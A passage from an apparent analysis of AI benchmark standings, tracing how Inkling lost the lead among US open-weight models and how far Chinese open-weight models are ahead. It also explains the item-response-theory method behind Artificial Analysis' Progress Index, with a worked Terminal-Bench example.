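| General | 31.7 | 22.9 | 2.2 |

Almost half of the difference is in office work, where Inkling was already behind several Chinese models in July.

### Who leads among US open-weight models now

Inkling lost its lead among US open-weight models on October 15, exactly three months after its release. Artificial Analysis named Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL the new leader, with a score of 26 on version 4.3.2 of the index to Inkling's 25. A one-point lead is weak evidence that the Nvidia model was better, but larger leads soon followed.

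Thinking Machines Lab's newer models score higher than Inkling on version 5.0.2 of the index. Inkling 2 Small scores 31 and Inkling 2 Mini scores 20, while Inkling and Inkling-Small both score 13. Inkling 2 Mini is a looped transformer, which runs its input through the same layers several times to get more computation out of fewer parameters. Inkling 2 Small costs less per task than Inkling ($1.18 compared with $1.35) but takes about 21 minutes, compared with ten for Inkling.

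The best US open-weight model therefore scores at least 31. That model may not be Inkling 2 Small, because Artificial Analysis had begun to cover Meta's open-weight model, Muse Spark Open, by November 9.

The Chinese models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 still led the open-weight models on version 4.3, with scores somewhere between 42 and 47, while Inkling scored 26. If Inkling was still the best US open-weight model, as the October announcement suggests, China's lead was at least 16 points. On October 23, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro fourth among all models and expected it to lead the open-weight models once its weights were released. Raschka reported in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the weights became public on November 4.

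Kimi K3.1 Pro probably leads Inkling 2 Small by more than five points and the original Inkling by more than 20. It entered the ranking in fourth place, so it should score higher than Claude Haiku 5.5 and Meta's Muse Ember, two cheap closed models that scored 36 in November.

### The Progress Index

Artificial Analysis now publishes a second measure, the Progress Index, which is better suited to comparisons over time. Artificial Analysis' *AI Trends* describes it as an estimate of general capability based on item response theory. Examiners use this method to compare students who sat different papers. In its common form, each model has an ability θ, and each test has a difficulty b and a value a for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones:

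expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The fit estimates the abilities and difficulties that together best explain all the results. Results from models that took both an old and a new test show how much harder the new one is. With a set to 1 for both editions of Terminal-Bench, Inkling's fall from 55% to 1% implies that the new edition is 4.8 units harder. GLM-5.2's fall from 78% to 1% implies 5.9. The fit finds a compromise between such estimates and explains the fall by the test's difficulty, leaving each model's ability where it was. It can also rate a model that skipped some tests, and GLM-5.2's page has a Progress Index chart although the model has no version 5 total.

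The method can't recover information that a test never provided. In this formula, one task provides a² × p × (1 − p) of information about a model's ability, where p is the model's chance of success. With a = 1, that is 0.25 when p is 55% and 0.01 when p is 1%, so one task from the old Terminal-Bench provides about 25 times as much information about Inkling as one from the new edition. The older tests remain more informative for a model at Inkling's level, while the newer tests better distinguish the leading models. Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro first among the open-weight models on the Progress Index on December 3.
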